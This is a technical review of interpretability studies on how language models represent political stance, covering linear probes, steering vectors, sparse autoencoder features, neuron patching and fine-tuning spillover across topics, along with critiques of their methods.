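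Tam measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. At the start of the network, where the last token has collected little or no information from the words before it, predictions were close to guessing, and a probe that used SAE features instead of raw activations had an AUC of 0.53. The probe on raw activations reached 0.945 by layer 18, or 0.935 under cross-validation, and was still at about 0.94 at the final layer.

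The signal therefore becomes readable in the middle of the network, as it did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but it does not fade in later layers as theirs did. The difference probably arises because the studies measured different parts of the model. An attention head's output contains only what that head contributes, and a late head may contribute little about politics. The residual stream can keep what the middle layers added until the end of the network.

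The AUC seems almost too high, given that some of the tweets aren't about politics. Senators post about the Super Bowl, Palm Sunday and fresh snow as well as about taxes, and every tweet has a party label. A probe that gets the party right for a tweet about snow must be using something like the topic or the author's style, because the tweet doesn't express a political stance.

### What the probe finds that simpler methods miss

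Tam also tried the difference between the two parties' average activations. At layer 18, its AUC was only 0.715, much lower than that of the other method for finding a direction between the same groups.

The reason is that subtracting averages ignores everything else that varies among tweets. Imagine that Republicans announce television appearances slightly more often than Democrats do, and that such announcements cause large changes in the activations. The difference between the averages will then point partly towards "television appearance", and those large changes will drown out the smaller ones that separate the parties. A logistic probe can learn weights that cancel them. In the textbook case, where both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, the best direction is

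$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\left(\mu_R - \mu_D\right)$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_D$ are the party averages and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary within each party. The simple method leaves out $\Sigma^{-1}$.

So party is easy to extract from the activations with enough labelled tweets, but it is far from the main difference between tweets. Political position stands out more when the texts share a subject. *Ideology as a Problem (2026)* plotted the activations of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for texts about globalisation and texts about the economy, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using labels. Left, centre and right texts fell roughly in that order along one dominant direction. Tam's two party labels could not have shown such an ordering. However, the paper inferred the ordering from inspecting plots, and the centre texts formed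 a dense band with considerable uncertainty around it.

The gap between 0.945 and 0.715 doesn't show which direction, if either, the model uses when it writes. The weights that best match the labels may rely on clues that have no effect on the model's output. Testing this would require an intervention such as steering.

The model also did worse than the probe when asked to name the party, answering correctly only 64.4 percent of the time, where guessing gives about 50 percent. That figure is an accuracy, so it is not directly comparable with an AUC. *The Neutral Mask*, Tam's later paper, reports scores that allow a fairer comparison. Democratic tweets scored -0.086 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.073, and Republican tweets scored 0.080, with a standard deviation of 0.097. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off at zero would correctly classify about 88 percent of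 Democratic tweets and 80 percent of Republican ones, or roughly 84 percent overall.

A difference of about twenty percentage points remains. It shows that a model's activations can contain information about party that is missing from its answer, which is a reason to study the activations. It does not show that the model is hiding a conclusion it has reached. The probe learned from more than 150,000 labelled tweets in each round of cross-validation, so it could pick up which hashtags, places and ongoing disputes go with which party in this collection. Nobody had trained the model to use those clues when answering. A different question, or a prompt with a few dozen labelled examples, might also have raised the model's accuracy.

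A classifier trained only on word counts from the same tweets would show how much the language model contributes. If it reached an AUC of 0.93, the probe's success would mostly show that the activations preserve the wording. If it scored well below that, the model would have to be computing something about party that isn't obvious from individual words.

### Zero on the scale is not the political centre

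A model whose activations score above zero on a trained probe is not necessarily conservative. In *The Neutral Mask*, almost all of the 84 unfinished sentences, on subjects from abortion to cooking a steak, scored on the Republican side in the Instruct model, with an average of 0.169, even though the completions were balanced.

That average is about twice the score of a typical Republican tweet, probably because unfinished sentences differ from tweets in ways unrelated to party and the probe's direction picks up part of that difference. Tam likewise concludes that the offset does not appear as a political stance in the output.

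Kim and colleagues' probes had a similar problem. When the three models wrote essays with no political role, the readings averaged 0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama and 0.048 for Vicuna, all slightly conservative. But when the same unsteered models wrote statements beginning "I believe that", GPT-4o judged the text to be liberal on average. The prompts differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they give reason to doubt that a reading of zero means politically neutral.

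Neither study's main measure of success could have exposed the fault, because rank correlation and AUC depend only on the order of the scores. Adding 0.2 to every score would leave both unchanged. To know whether a reading is left or right of centre, a researcher has to calibrate the probe with neutral texts in the same format. Without that step, a probe can support little more than claims that one text is further right than another similar text.

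### Whose position each probe captures

| | Probe on names | Probe on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Label | DW-NOMINATE score, from -1 to 1 | Party, Democratic or Republican |
| Input | A name in a fixed prompt | The text of a tweet |
| Examples | 552 | 190,491 |
| Where it looks | One attention head at a time (128 numbers) | The residual stream (4,096 numbers) |
| Best result | Rank correlation of 0.861 for one head | AUC of 0.945 at layer 18 |

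Unlike party labels, the vote scores show how far apart members of the same party are. They put Joe Manchin, then a conservative Democratic senator, far from Elizabeth Warren. The fixed prompt mentions no issue, so topic cannot explain the results. The probe on names captures the stance attributed to a speaker, which in practice is the model's representation of that speaker's reputation. The model might also infer something about a user from the politician they ask about, but the experiment was not designed to detect this.

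The tweets expose the probe to real political language, but they mix several of the possible signals. A tweet about the border differs from one about insulin prices in topic, and usually in its author's stance and party, and the probe can use any of these to predict the label. Its score is best understood as an estimate of how much a text resembles what Republicans in Congress post, which combines topic with attributed stance.

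Suppose we apply both probes while a model answers a question about whether the rich should pay higher taxes. A low score on either would suggest that what the model is writing resembles the words of a Democrat. This could be because the model favours higher taxes or because it is explaining why other people do.

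## Is one left–right axis enough?

Commentators usually placed France's National Front on the far right because of its nationalism, yet the party supported left-leaning economic policies. Hu and colleagues take this example from the website of the Political Compass Test. They argue that "left" and "right" each combine answers to separate questions, such as how a country should share its wealth and how much the state should control private life. The probes that Kim and colleagues trained on politicians' names, and those that Tam trained on tweets, return a single number, so they can't show when someone leans left on one question and right on another.

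### Two statements with the same score

Suppose we score statements on two axes, each from -1 (left) to 1 (right). The economic axis runs from equality to free markets, and the civil axis from personal liberty to state authority. The scores here are invented.

| Statement | Economic | Civil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Tax the rich to provide for the poor, and let the police read private messages" | -0.8 | 0.6 | -0.1 |
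| B: "Cut taxes on the rich, and stop the police from reading private messages" | 0.6 | -0.8 | -0.1 |

A single axis that averages the two scores puts both statements just left of centre, although they disagree about taxes and about the police. Unequal weights can separate them. If economics counts for 0.8 of the score and civil matters for 0.2, A scores -0.52 and B scores 0.32. A probe trained mostly on economic texts might learn weights like these. But with these weights, a harsh policing proposal that never mentions money (0 and 0.8) scores 0.16, the same as a mildly pro-market remark that never mentions the police (0.2 and 0). Any fixed weights will give some very different statements the same score.

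The zeros in that last comparison raise a further problem. A statement about taxes alone takes no position on policing, which is different from taking a moderate one. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) had two models place the sides of 28 debates on an economic and a social axis, and dealt with this by letting them mark an axis as not engaged. A probe can't do this because it returns a number for every text.

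### Four axes from a political quiz

In a study published in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2026, Hu and colleagues replaced the single axis with four from 8values, an online political quiz. For each pole of each axis, they listed 10 to 16 terms, some of which appear below.

| Dimension | Left pole | Right pole |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality: progressive tax, planned economy | Market: flat tax, deregulation |
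| Diplomatic | Globe: world government, immigration | Nation: sovereignty, border control |
| Civil | Liberty: free expression, autonomy | Authority: centralisation, censorship |
| Society | Progress: science, technology | Tradition: religion, status quo |

"Liberty" here means civil liberties, not economic ones, according to IDRlabs, a quiz website whose version of 8values the researchers cite. The researchers chose to make liberty the left pole, which gives some odd results. A communist government that censors the press counts as right-leaning on the civil axis, and an American who opposes gun licensing as an intrusion on personal freedom counts as left-leaning.

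The training statements are based on 970 news headlines on 17 topics, taken from AllSides, a website that rates the political bias of American media. For each headline, GPT-4o wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement. It was instructed to pretend to be an assistant with a particular political leaning that especially supported one of the listed concepts. For example, in its left-leaning response to a headline that stocks were soaring while people's outlook remained bleak, GPT-4o complained that the benefits of growth were unevenly distributed and called for stronger government intervention. In its right-leaning response, it blamed government intervention and high taxes, and proposed a flat tax. The full dataset has about 10,000 statements.

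Both statements in a contrastive pair respond to the same headline, so a probe cannot tell them apart by topic. This improves on tweets labelled by party, where topic and party often go together. But the instructions named a general leaning as well as a concept, so a left-leaning statement about the economy may also include other things that GPT-4o associates with the left. Some statements also repeat the listed terms almost word for word, which gives a probe an easy clue. The labels record the side GPT-4o was told to take, so any direction learned from them represents an attributed stance.

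### Three ways to find a direction

Hu and colleagues added the words "The leaning is" to each statement and recorded the activation at the last token. The model is about to name a leaning at that point, so the activation probably contains part of its answer to an explicit question about the statement. In a test on economic statements from outside the dataset, probes also worked without the added words from the middle layers onward, though the words improved accuracy more than the other prompt wording the researchers tried.

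Let $h_i^L$ and $h_i^R$ be the activations at one layer for the left-leaning and right-leaning statements in pair $i$, and let $d_i = h_i^L - h_i^R$. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages the differences over all $N$ pairs:

$$u_{\text{CAA}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that this vector is the best single shift for turning one side's activations into the other's, because no other vector $v$ gives a smaller average of $\lVert h_i^L - h_i^R - v \rVert^2$. That makes it a natural choice for steering, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that it may not be the best direction for telling the two sides apart.

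Representation engineering (RepE) instead uses the first principal component, the direction along which the data vary most. Im and Li describe a version that works on the differences:

$$u_{\text{RepE}} = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(v \cdot (d_i - \bar{d})\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, which principal component analysis normally subtracts first. It is also the CAA vector, so if every left-leaning statement differed from its partner by exactly the same shift, subtracting the average would leave nothing for this method to find. *EasySteer* (2025) describes an alternative that measures each activation from the midpoint of its own pair. The two activations then become $d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$, which average to zero, so subtracting the average doesn't remove the shared shift. In either version, $v$ and $-v$ capture the same amount of variation, so researchers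 have to use the labels to decide which end is left.

The third method is a logistic probe. With $y_j = 1$ for a left-leaning statement and 0 for a right-leaning one, it finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\Big] + \lambda\lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad p_j = \sigma(w \cdot h_j + b)$$

where $M$ is the number of statements and the last term is the penalty on large weights that Kim and colleagues also used.

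### How well each method detects a stance

The researchers tested all three methods on eight open models with one to eight billion parameters. For each model and dimension, they reported the accuracy on statements held out from training, using the best layer. The table shows the average over the four dimensions, in percent.

| Model | Probe | CAA | RepE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | 92.8 | 74.7 | 53.0 |
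| Llama3-3B | 94.5 | 74.3 | 53.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 96.5 | 92.3 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-1B | 91.8 | 64.4 | 50.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 94.9 | 87.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.7 | 80.8 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.0 | 91.5 | 83.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.0 | 89.5 | 54.4 |

The probe was least accurate on the civil dimension in every model. Its average accuracy across the eight models was 89.5 percent for civil statements, compared with 94.2 percent for society, 96.8 percent for economics and 97.7 percent for diplomacy. This may be because political writers don't consistently associate liberty with the left, or because the civil statements are less clear.

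RepE did little better than guessing in half of the models, possibly because its first component captures something other than stance, most likely topic. Im and Li saw a similar mismatch when they applied RepE to examples of a model accepting or resisting correction. The two groups varied along a direction nearly perpendicular to the RepE vector.

Hu and colleagues attribute the weak results to RepE being unsupervised. They cite *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of detecting hundreds of concepts in two Gemma models. Linear probes had an average AUC of 0.940, and a RepE-style method had 0.712. But *AxBench* took differences between randomly paired texts, which usually differ in topic. The political pairs share a headline, so taking differences within them should remove most of the topic. Topic could still dominate if Hu and colleagues applied the analysis to the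 activations themselves rather than to the differences, and their description fits either procedure.

The individual scores point to a more mundane fault in how CAA and RepE classified statements. Both used the sign of $h \cdot u$, with no constant like the probe's $b$. If all the activations share a large common part, $h \cdot u$ can be positive for every statement, left or right. A classifier that gives every statement the same label scores exactly 50 percent on a balanced test set. RepE scored exactly 50.00 percent on the civil dimension in Gemma-1B at the best of 26 layers, whereas random guessing would almost certainly have beaten 50 percent at one of those layers. CAA shows a similar pattern in the same model, scoring 51.0 percent on diplomacy, where the probe reached 96.3 percent.

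At least some of RepE's apparent failure probably comes from a missing cut-off, so its direction may be better than the accuracy suggests. Subtracting the average training activation before taking the dot product would test this, as would reporting AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. An AUC that was also close to 0.5 would mean that the first component doesn't capture the stance.

Reporting the best layer also raises the scores if the researchers chose it using the same test statements. Suppose there are 1,000 test statements and a method guesses at random on each of 32 layers. Its accuracy will vary by about 1.6 points from layer to layer, and the best layer will score around 53 percent. For a probe with a true accuracy of 95 percent, the same calculation gives a gain of less than 1.5 points. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the actual gains should be smaller. The choice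 of layer therefore matters little for the probes, but it makes a RepE average of 53 percent hard to distinguish from chance.

### The comparison with a single axis

A single-axis probe, trained on all the statements at once with only the labels "left" and "right", also did fairly well on held-out statements from the same dataset. Hu and colleagues say this prompted them to look elsewhere for an advantage of the specialised probes, and they found one on statements from the 8values quiz and from an AllSides page where readers rate their own bias. In Llama3-8B, the single-axis probe became less accurate on these statements, while the specialised probes stayed accurate. The text doesn't give the size of the gap.

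The quiz statements were not a fully independent test, because the researchers had also used 8values to define the concepts in their training data. In one version of the comparison, the specialised probes also had an advantage because each received only statements about its own dimension, such as economic statements for the economic probe. To use the probes this way on new text, someone must first sort the text by dimension, which the single-axis probe doesn't require.

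In the other version, each probe classified the outside statements from all four dimensions. A high score here would show that the probes were accurate but would weaken the argument, because an economic probe that can also tell left from right on censorship and religion must have learned something that the dimensions share.

### What "disentangled" means here

Hu and colleagues claim that their method separates political concepts that a single axis confuses. Their main example uses RepE vectors from Llama3-8B. At layer 8, the vectors for economic equality (left) and civil authority (right) had a similarity of 0.85. By layer 28 it had fallen to -0.17. The measure is cosine similarity,

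$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and -1 for opposites.

The method cannot explain this change, because it is the same at both layers. It computes each dimension's vector from that dimension's statements alone, and nothing in the calculation pushes the vectors apart. If training on separate dimensions were enough to separate the concepts, they would already be separate at layer 8. More likely, the model's later layers represent the concepts differently. The researchers partly accept this when they write that the concepts separate "as representations pass forward to later layers". Their vectors may measure a separation that the model produces, which would still be a useful finding about the model.

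The high similarity at layer 8 may not have been a confusion, either. Equality and authority both imply a more active state, while markets and civil liberty imply a less active one. The researchers' sample terms for equality and authority both include "regulation", and in their plot of layer 20, the market statements overlap with the liberty statements. If an early layer grouped concepts by the size of the state, it would be tracking a familiar political distinction, even though it would look confused to someone who expected left and right.

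The 0.85 similarity between equality and authority may simply result from the arbitrary sign of a principal component. By default, the researchers treat the right-hand end of each dimension as the reverse of the left-hand end, so this similarity implies one of -0.85 between equality and liberty. If RepE barely separates left from right at layer 8, the labels are little help in telling which end of the component is which, and one wrong sign would turn -0.85 into 0.85. The logistic probe is less exposed to this problem because training on the labels fixes its sign. The caption of the heatmap that the paper cites for the 0.85 also lists liberty, progress, authority and tradition, but not equality, so readers can't be sure which pair of concepts the two values describe.

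Low similarity would be weak evidence of separation even without these problems. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine similarity that is typically within about 0.016 of zero, so being nearly at right angles is unremarkable. And two directions at right angles can still give related scores. If $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary across texts, the scores from directions $u$ and $v$ vary together by

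$$\operatorname{Cov}(u \cdot h,\; v \cdot h) = u^{\top}\Sigma\, v$$

which can be large even when $u \cdot v = 0$. If most texts that favour redistribution also favour civil liberty, the two scores will rise and fall together whatever the angle between the vectors.

Statements that mix the dimensions would make a better test. For example, one statement could argue for higher taxes on the rich and more police surveillance, and another for the same taxes but limits on surveillance. An economic probe that has isolated economics should give both the same score, while a civil probe should give them opposite scores. The dataset has no deliberate mixtures like these, since each statement argues for one pole of one dimension.

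### Where one axis works

The case for a single axis is strongest for American politicians, because the first DW-NOMINATE dimension alone accounts for most of the variation in their votes. Researchers have usually interpreted the second dimension as social issues that cut across the parties. According to *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023), some now think it separates opponents of the political establishment from its supporters. The two dimensions have a correlation of only 0.317 among senators, so the second contains separate information, but that information helps to predict relatively few votes.

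Ordinary Americans are less consistent than members of Congress. The variances that Aldahoul and colleagues computed imply that a typical member takes the same side about 95 percent of the time, and the median voter about 73 percent. Part of the gap arises because the two groups faced different questions and party discipline makes lawmakers more consistent. Still, one number poorly describes a voter who takes the other side on more than a quarter of questions. Pew Research Center's *Why the typology quiz questions are asked the way they are* gives a similar reason for the design of its political quiz, which aims to show how people's values on several dimensions relate to each other.

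This matters for the choice of training data. Lawmakers' opinions on one issue predict their opinions on others unusually well, so a probe trained on lawmakers may do worse on messages from users whose opinions are more mixed.

Language models' economic and social positions also tend to go together. When *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) plotted models' economic scores against their social scores, the points lay close to a diagonal line. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, 2026) concludes that single-axis evaluations are insufficient. Yet in its audit of 26 models, 96.3 percent of placements fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the two-axis map, so the second axis did little to tell the models apart.

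*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested the bundling directly by giving seven commercial models a quiz with the same four axes. Each model received a description of a political persona and was asked to answer accordingly. All seven came closer to the requested position when it was left-wing and progressive, or right-wing and traditional, than when it was a mixture. The difference was between 5.8 and 12.9 points on a 100-point scale.

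In another experiment, the personas specified a view on economics and on government power but did not mention tradition or progress. Each model's scores on tradition and progress still varied, over a range 31.7 to 62.1 points wide depending on the model. But the scores did not follow the pattern a single axis would produce. The right-wing authoritarian persona moved all seven models to the traditional side, while the left-wing authoritarian persona kept them all on the progressive side. Four of the models also landed in the correct quarter of the map for every combination of economics and government power, including the mixed ones. So models can take mixed positions, although these are harder for most models to reach. Bućan and colleagues warn that the quiz may cause some of the connection between the axes, because a single question can count towards several of them.

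These results come from models' answers, and there is less evidence from inside the models. Zhang's portrait experiment seemed to support one shared dimension, but Zhang also found that directions learned from lawmakers' scores transferred well to detecting political bias in text and less well to simulating votes. Zhang infers that models represent ideology in several partly separate structures. That is consistent with several axes, but the weaker transfer may also be because simulated votes are harder to influence.

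One axis is probably enough for judging whether a text sounds more like a Democrat or a Republican in Congress. It is a poor choice for judging a model's policy positions, because a model that favours both redistribution and police surveillance would get the same near-zero score as a centrist. Researchers who start with several scores can average them later, but they can't recover the separate scores from an average.

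Using several axes requires choosing them, and 8values is only one possible set. Hu and colleagues put a headline about an anti-abortion march in the civil dimension, which runs from liberty to authority. The right-leaning statement that GPT-4o wrote for it appeals to "moral clarity", which would fit at least as well under tradition.

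## Which neurons and features carry political content?

A direction in activation space does not show which parts of the network produce it, so researchers have looked for those parts among the model's neurons and among the features that a sparse autoencoder learns from its activations.

A neuron in this work is one unit of a layer's MLP. The MLP turns the residual stream $r$ into a longer list of numbers, one per neuron. Each neuron then adds its own fixed vector $v_i$ to the stream, in proportion to its number $a_i(r)$:

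$$\mathrm{MLP}(r) = \sum_i a_i(r)\,v_i$$

Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total.

### Training on one topic changes the others

Fine-tuning a model on one political topic can shift its answers on others, and the search for political neurons grew out of this side effect. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), researchers trained one copy of Llama-2-7B on left-leaning answers about guns and another on right-leaning ones. On questions about the economy, the left-trained copy gave right-leaning answers less than 1 percent of the time, while the right-trained copy gave them 55 percent of the time. On gender, the right-trained copy gave them only 18 percent of the time, so some topics are more closely tied than others.

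Fine-tuning can shift a model's politics even when the training data isn't openly partisan. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions, which were written in dry academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it to the left. Training on 100 conversational answers that favoured country music raised the model's score on a test of hard-right views from 0.09 to 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1.

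Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt shifted its answers in the same direction, though by less. The links between topics must therefore exist before fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues think the model infers an ideological identity from the examples and applies it to other topics. If they are right, whatever causes the spillover may represent a kind of person more than a set of policies.

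### Scoring neurons by what fine-tuning changes

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, looks for the neurons behind the spillover. The researchers reused the 2024 study's data, which consists of about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. They fine-tuned twelve copies of each of four open models, one left-leaning and one right-leaning copy for each topic.

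To score neurons for a topic $t$, they ran its left and right copies on the same questions and answers and compared each neuron's activation at every token of the answers:

$$S_i(t) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}(j) - a_i^{\text{left}}(j)\right)^2}$$

Here $T$ is the number of answer tokens. Both copies receive the same text, so any difference between them comes from how fine-tuning changed their weights. A high score means that the neuron's activation differs greatly between the left-trained and right-trained copies. The neuron may not have responded to politics in the original model, and because the differences are squared, the score doesn't show which copy has the higher activation.

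For each topic, the researchers kept the neurons that scored above a cut-off. They called neurons that passed on all six topics "general political neurons" and the rest of each topic's list "topic-specific". General neurons made up about 4.35 percent of the total and topic-specific ones about 0.65 percent. The two shares add up to 5 percent because the researchers set the cut-off at that level.

The split between the two groups is more informative. If each list contains the top 5 percent of neurons, about 87 percent of the neurons on each list also appear on all five others. Six random lists of that size would share almost no neurons. But the overlap need not be political, because some neurons may change a lot during fine-tuning on any subject. Scoring pairs of model copies trained on contrasting non-political answers would show how many of the "general" neurons are of this kind.

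"Topic-specific" is also a loose name, because these neurons can be shared by up to five topics. A neuron on the economy list counts as specific to the economy even if it also passes on crime, gender, immigration and race, as long as it fails on science.

### Moving the neurons' activity into the original model

The researchers then used a technique called activation patching to test whether the neurons affect what a model writes. They recorded the neurons' activations in a right-leaning copy of the model and inserted them into the original as it answered, without changing anything else. In Llama 3.1 8B, the general group contains about 20,000 neurons and a topic-specific group about 3,000.

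GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer left (-1) or right (1), and the model's stance was the average of these labels. Without patching, Llama 3.1 8B scored -0.78 on the economy (89 percent of its answers were labelled left) and -0.23 on crime. The published prompt instructs the model to reflect "a leaning perspective" without specifying which one, and GPT-4o-mini had no neutral label, so the scores have the same limits as those from forced-choice questionnaires.

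Patching the general neurons moved Llama 3.1 8B to the right across the topics. Patching a topic-specific group moved the model mainly on that topic, with small shifts on the others. The other three models behaved similarly.

So these neurons can transfer a trained copy's stance to a model that never had the training, but it is less clear whether they are special. Most of them are in the layers closest to the output, so copying 20,000 activations there may transfer much of what the right-leaning copy was about to write. Patching the same number of other neurons from the same layers would test this. The researchers report a comparison with random neurons for their next experiment but not for this one.

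The description suggests that the patched activations for each topic's questions came from the copy trained on that topic, so questions on race, for example, used activations from the copy trained on race. If so, a shift on every topic would show that the same neurons carry each topic's training, but not that training on one topic affects answers on the others through those neurons.

### Freezing the general neurons

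The freezing experiment addresses spillover more directly. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on right-leaning answers, this time blocking any change to the general neurons' output weights. They measured spillover from a training topic $t$ by how far the model's stance $S_i$ moved on the five other topics:

$$R_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i \neq t}\left(S_i^{\text{tuned}} - S_i^{\text{original}}\right)^2}$$

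The table shows this score averaged over the six training topics.

| Model | Nothing frozen | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The researchers report that freezing the general neurons cut spillover by 20 percent on average. In three of the four models, that figure matches a drop of about 0.20 in the spillover score. As a share of the original spillover, the cut was 33 to 40 percent. Freezing random neurons made little difference, so the choice of neurons matters. With the general neurons frozen, the models still learned the stance they were taught on the training topic.

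The benefit varied by topic. In Llama 3.1 8B, spillover from training on crime fell from 0.85 to 0.43, but spillover from training on science fell only from 0.55 to 0.51.

When the researchers froze more neurons by raising the cut-off from 5 to 25 percent, the average spillover in Llama 3.1 8B rose back to 0.58. They attribute this to separating general neurons from topic-specific ones less precisely. But a looser cut-off only adds neurons to the frozen group, so the original general neurons were still frozen. If spillover had to pass through them, it should have stayed low. Spillover probably occurred through other parts of the model during fine-tuning, which would mean that it can pass through the general neurons but doesn't have to.

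### Breaking activations into features

Single neurons are awkward units to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions and so has to overlap them. Sparse autoencoders try to undo the overlap. The kind that Tam used on the tweets, called TopK, computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W h + c), \qquad h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

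where $h$ is the activation, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ is its strength. Training adjusts $W$, $c$, $b$ and the directions to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the real one. Tam's dictionary had 32,768 features, eight for every number in the residual stream. The TopK step keeps the 64 strongest and sets the others to zero. An earlier version penalised activity without capping it, and more than 27,000 features were active for the average tweet, far too many to interpret.

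To measure how much party information the features retained, Tam trained a second probe on the feature strengths alone. At layer 18 its cross-validated AUC was 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the probe on raw activations. By the final layer both were about 0.94. Tam concludes that partisanship is spread over many directions in the middle of the network and is concentrated in fewer, clearer features in later layers.

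The gap at layer 18 could also arise because training rewards autoencoders mostly for reconstructing large, common patterns, and party was a fairly small part of the variation among tweets. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for 71 percent of the variance, but the TopK type recovered only 43 percent of the true features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

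The same study found that, on real language models, autoencoders with some components fixed at or near random values predicted concepts from a few features almost as well as fully trained ones (0.69 against 0.72). Tam's 0.911 therefore shows only that the dictionary preserves most of the party information. To show that it has found the model's own political categories, the dictionary would also have to outperform one made of random directions.

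### What the top thirty tweets prove

Tam ranked the features by the size of their weight in the second probe and read the thirty tweets that most strongly activated each top feature. Five of the top ten features were recognisably political. All thirty tweets for feature 9036 were Republican, with attacks on the administration over the IRS, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. All thirty for feature 19268 were Democratic tweets about voting rights and democracy.

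Feature 7612 also ranked in the top ten, but its tweets were angry posts from both parties, split 16 to 14. Tam attributes its high rank to how much its activation varies. It may also help the probe by correcting for other features, which can give a feature a large weight in a regression with thousands of inputs. For instance, if Republican attacks activate both 9036 and a general "conflict" feature, the weight on the conflict feature can correct for the part of 9036's activation that reflects only anger.

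A 30–0 split is far too lopsided to be luck, even among 32,768 features, but it describes only a feature's strongest examples. With 64 active features per tweet, the average feature fires on about 370 of the 190,491 tweets, so the top thirty are around 8 percent of those. A feature's weaker activations can be on unrelated topics. In *The Neutral Mask*, 28 of the top thirty tweets for feature 12677 fit the description of Democratic advocacy on abortion and guns, but in the base model the feature also fired, more weakly, on prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

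Tam's two papers also label the same feature numbers differently. In the later paper, 9036 is "anti-Biden attack rhetoric" and 19268 is progressive legislative advocacy. The earlier and later labels apply to different tweets. A Democratic tweet in favour of cheaper child care fits the later label for 19268 but not the earlier one. For 9036, a Republican attack on the Obama administration in late 2016, when the tweets begin, fits only the earlier label. Collecting such tweets and checking whether the feature fires on them would be a fairer test than rereading the examples that suggested the label.

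Fluent feature labels are also easy to produce, even for partly random autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues measured how well automatic descriptions of features predicted when those features would fire. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and the partly random ones 0.87.

### Are features causal handles?

Even an accurate label describes only the text that activates a feature, not how the feature affects the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in two Gemma 2 models separately on how closely they match the words that trigger them and how strongly they promote related words in the output. Few features scored high on both. One that fired on the word "primary" failed to bring that idea into the text, and at high strength it made the model write "school" repeatedly.

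*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) found that a feature's effect can change with the strength of the push. It studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active on disclaimers about being an AI. Without a push, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. A strong push along the feature removed all the disclaimers, and a moderate one replaced them with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. A similar feature in a Gemma model had a cleaner effect, making the model speak as "we". So a feature found through attacks on Biden might produce more attacks at one strength and something else at another.

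Removing a feature is not decisive either. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that an autoencoder may split one concept among several features, so the others still carry the concept when researchers ablate one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen saw something like this with three features of their Qwen model. The model could still write a recipe when they suppressed any one of the three, but it filled the recipe with placeholder words when they suppressed all of them. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), researchers removed 300 features one at a time, chosen partly because they correlated with whether a model's answers were right. On average, this changed how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The features may only accompany correctness, or others may take over when one is removed.

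Choosing features by their statistical link to a label, as Tam did with probe weights, is a reasonable way to find candidates but not the best way to find features for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reached this conclusion across several tasks and steering methods. Steering with features 9036 and 19268 gave the base model's text a matching partisan slant, which is some evidence that they have a causal role, but the instruct model's text stayed balanced.

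Prompting is a useful baseline for judging how well a feature steers a model's output. AxBench rated steered answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the target concept. At one of the two layers tested in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, prompting scored 1.075 and autoencoder features scored 0.191. When Arad and colleagues dropped the features that had little effect on the output, the autoencoder score rose to 0.546.

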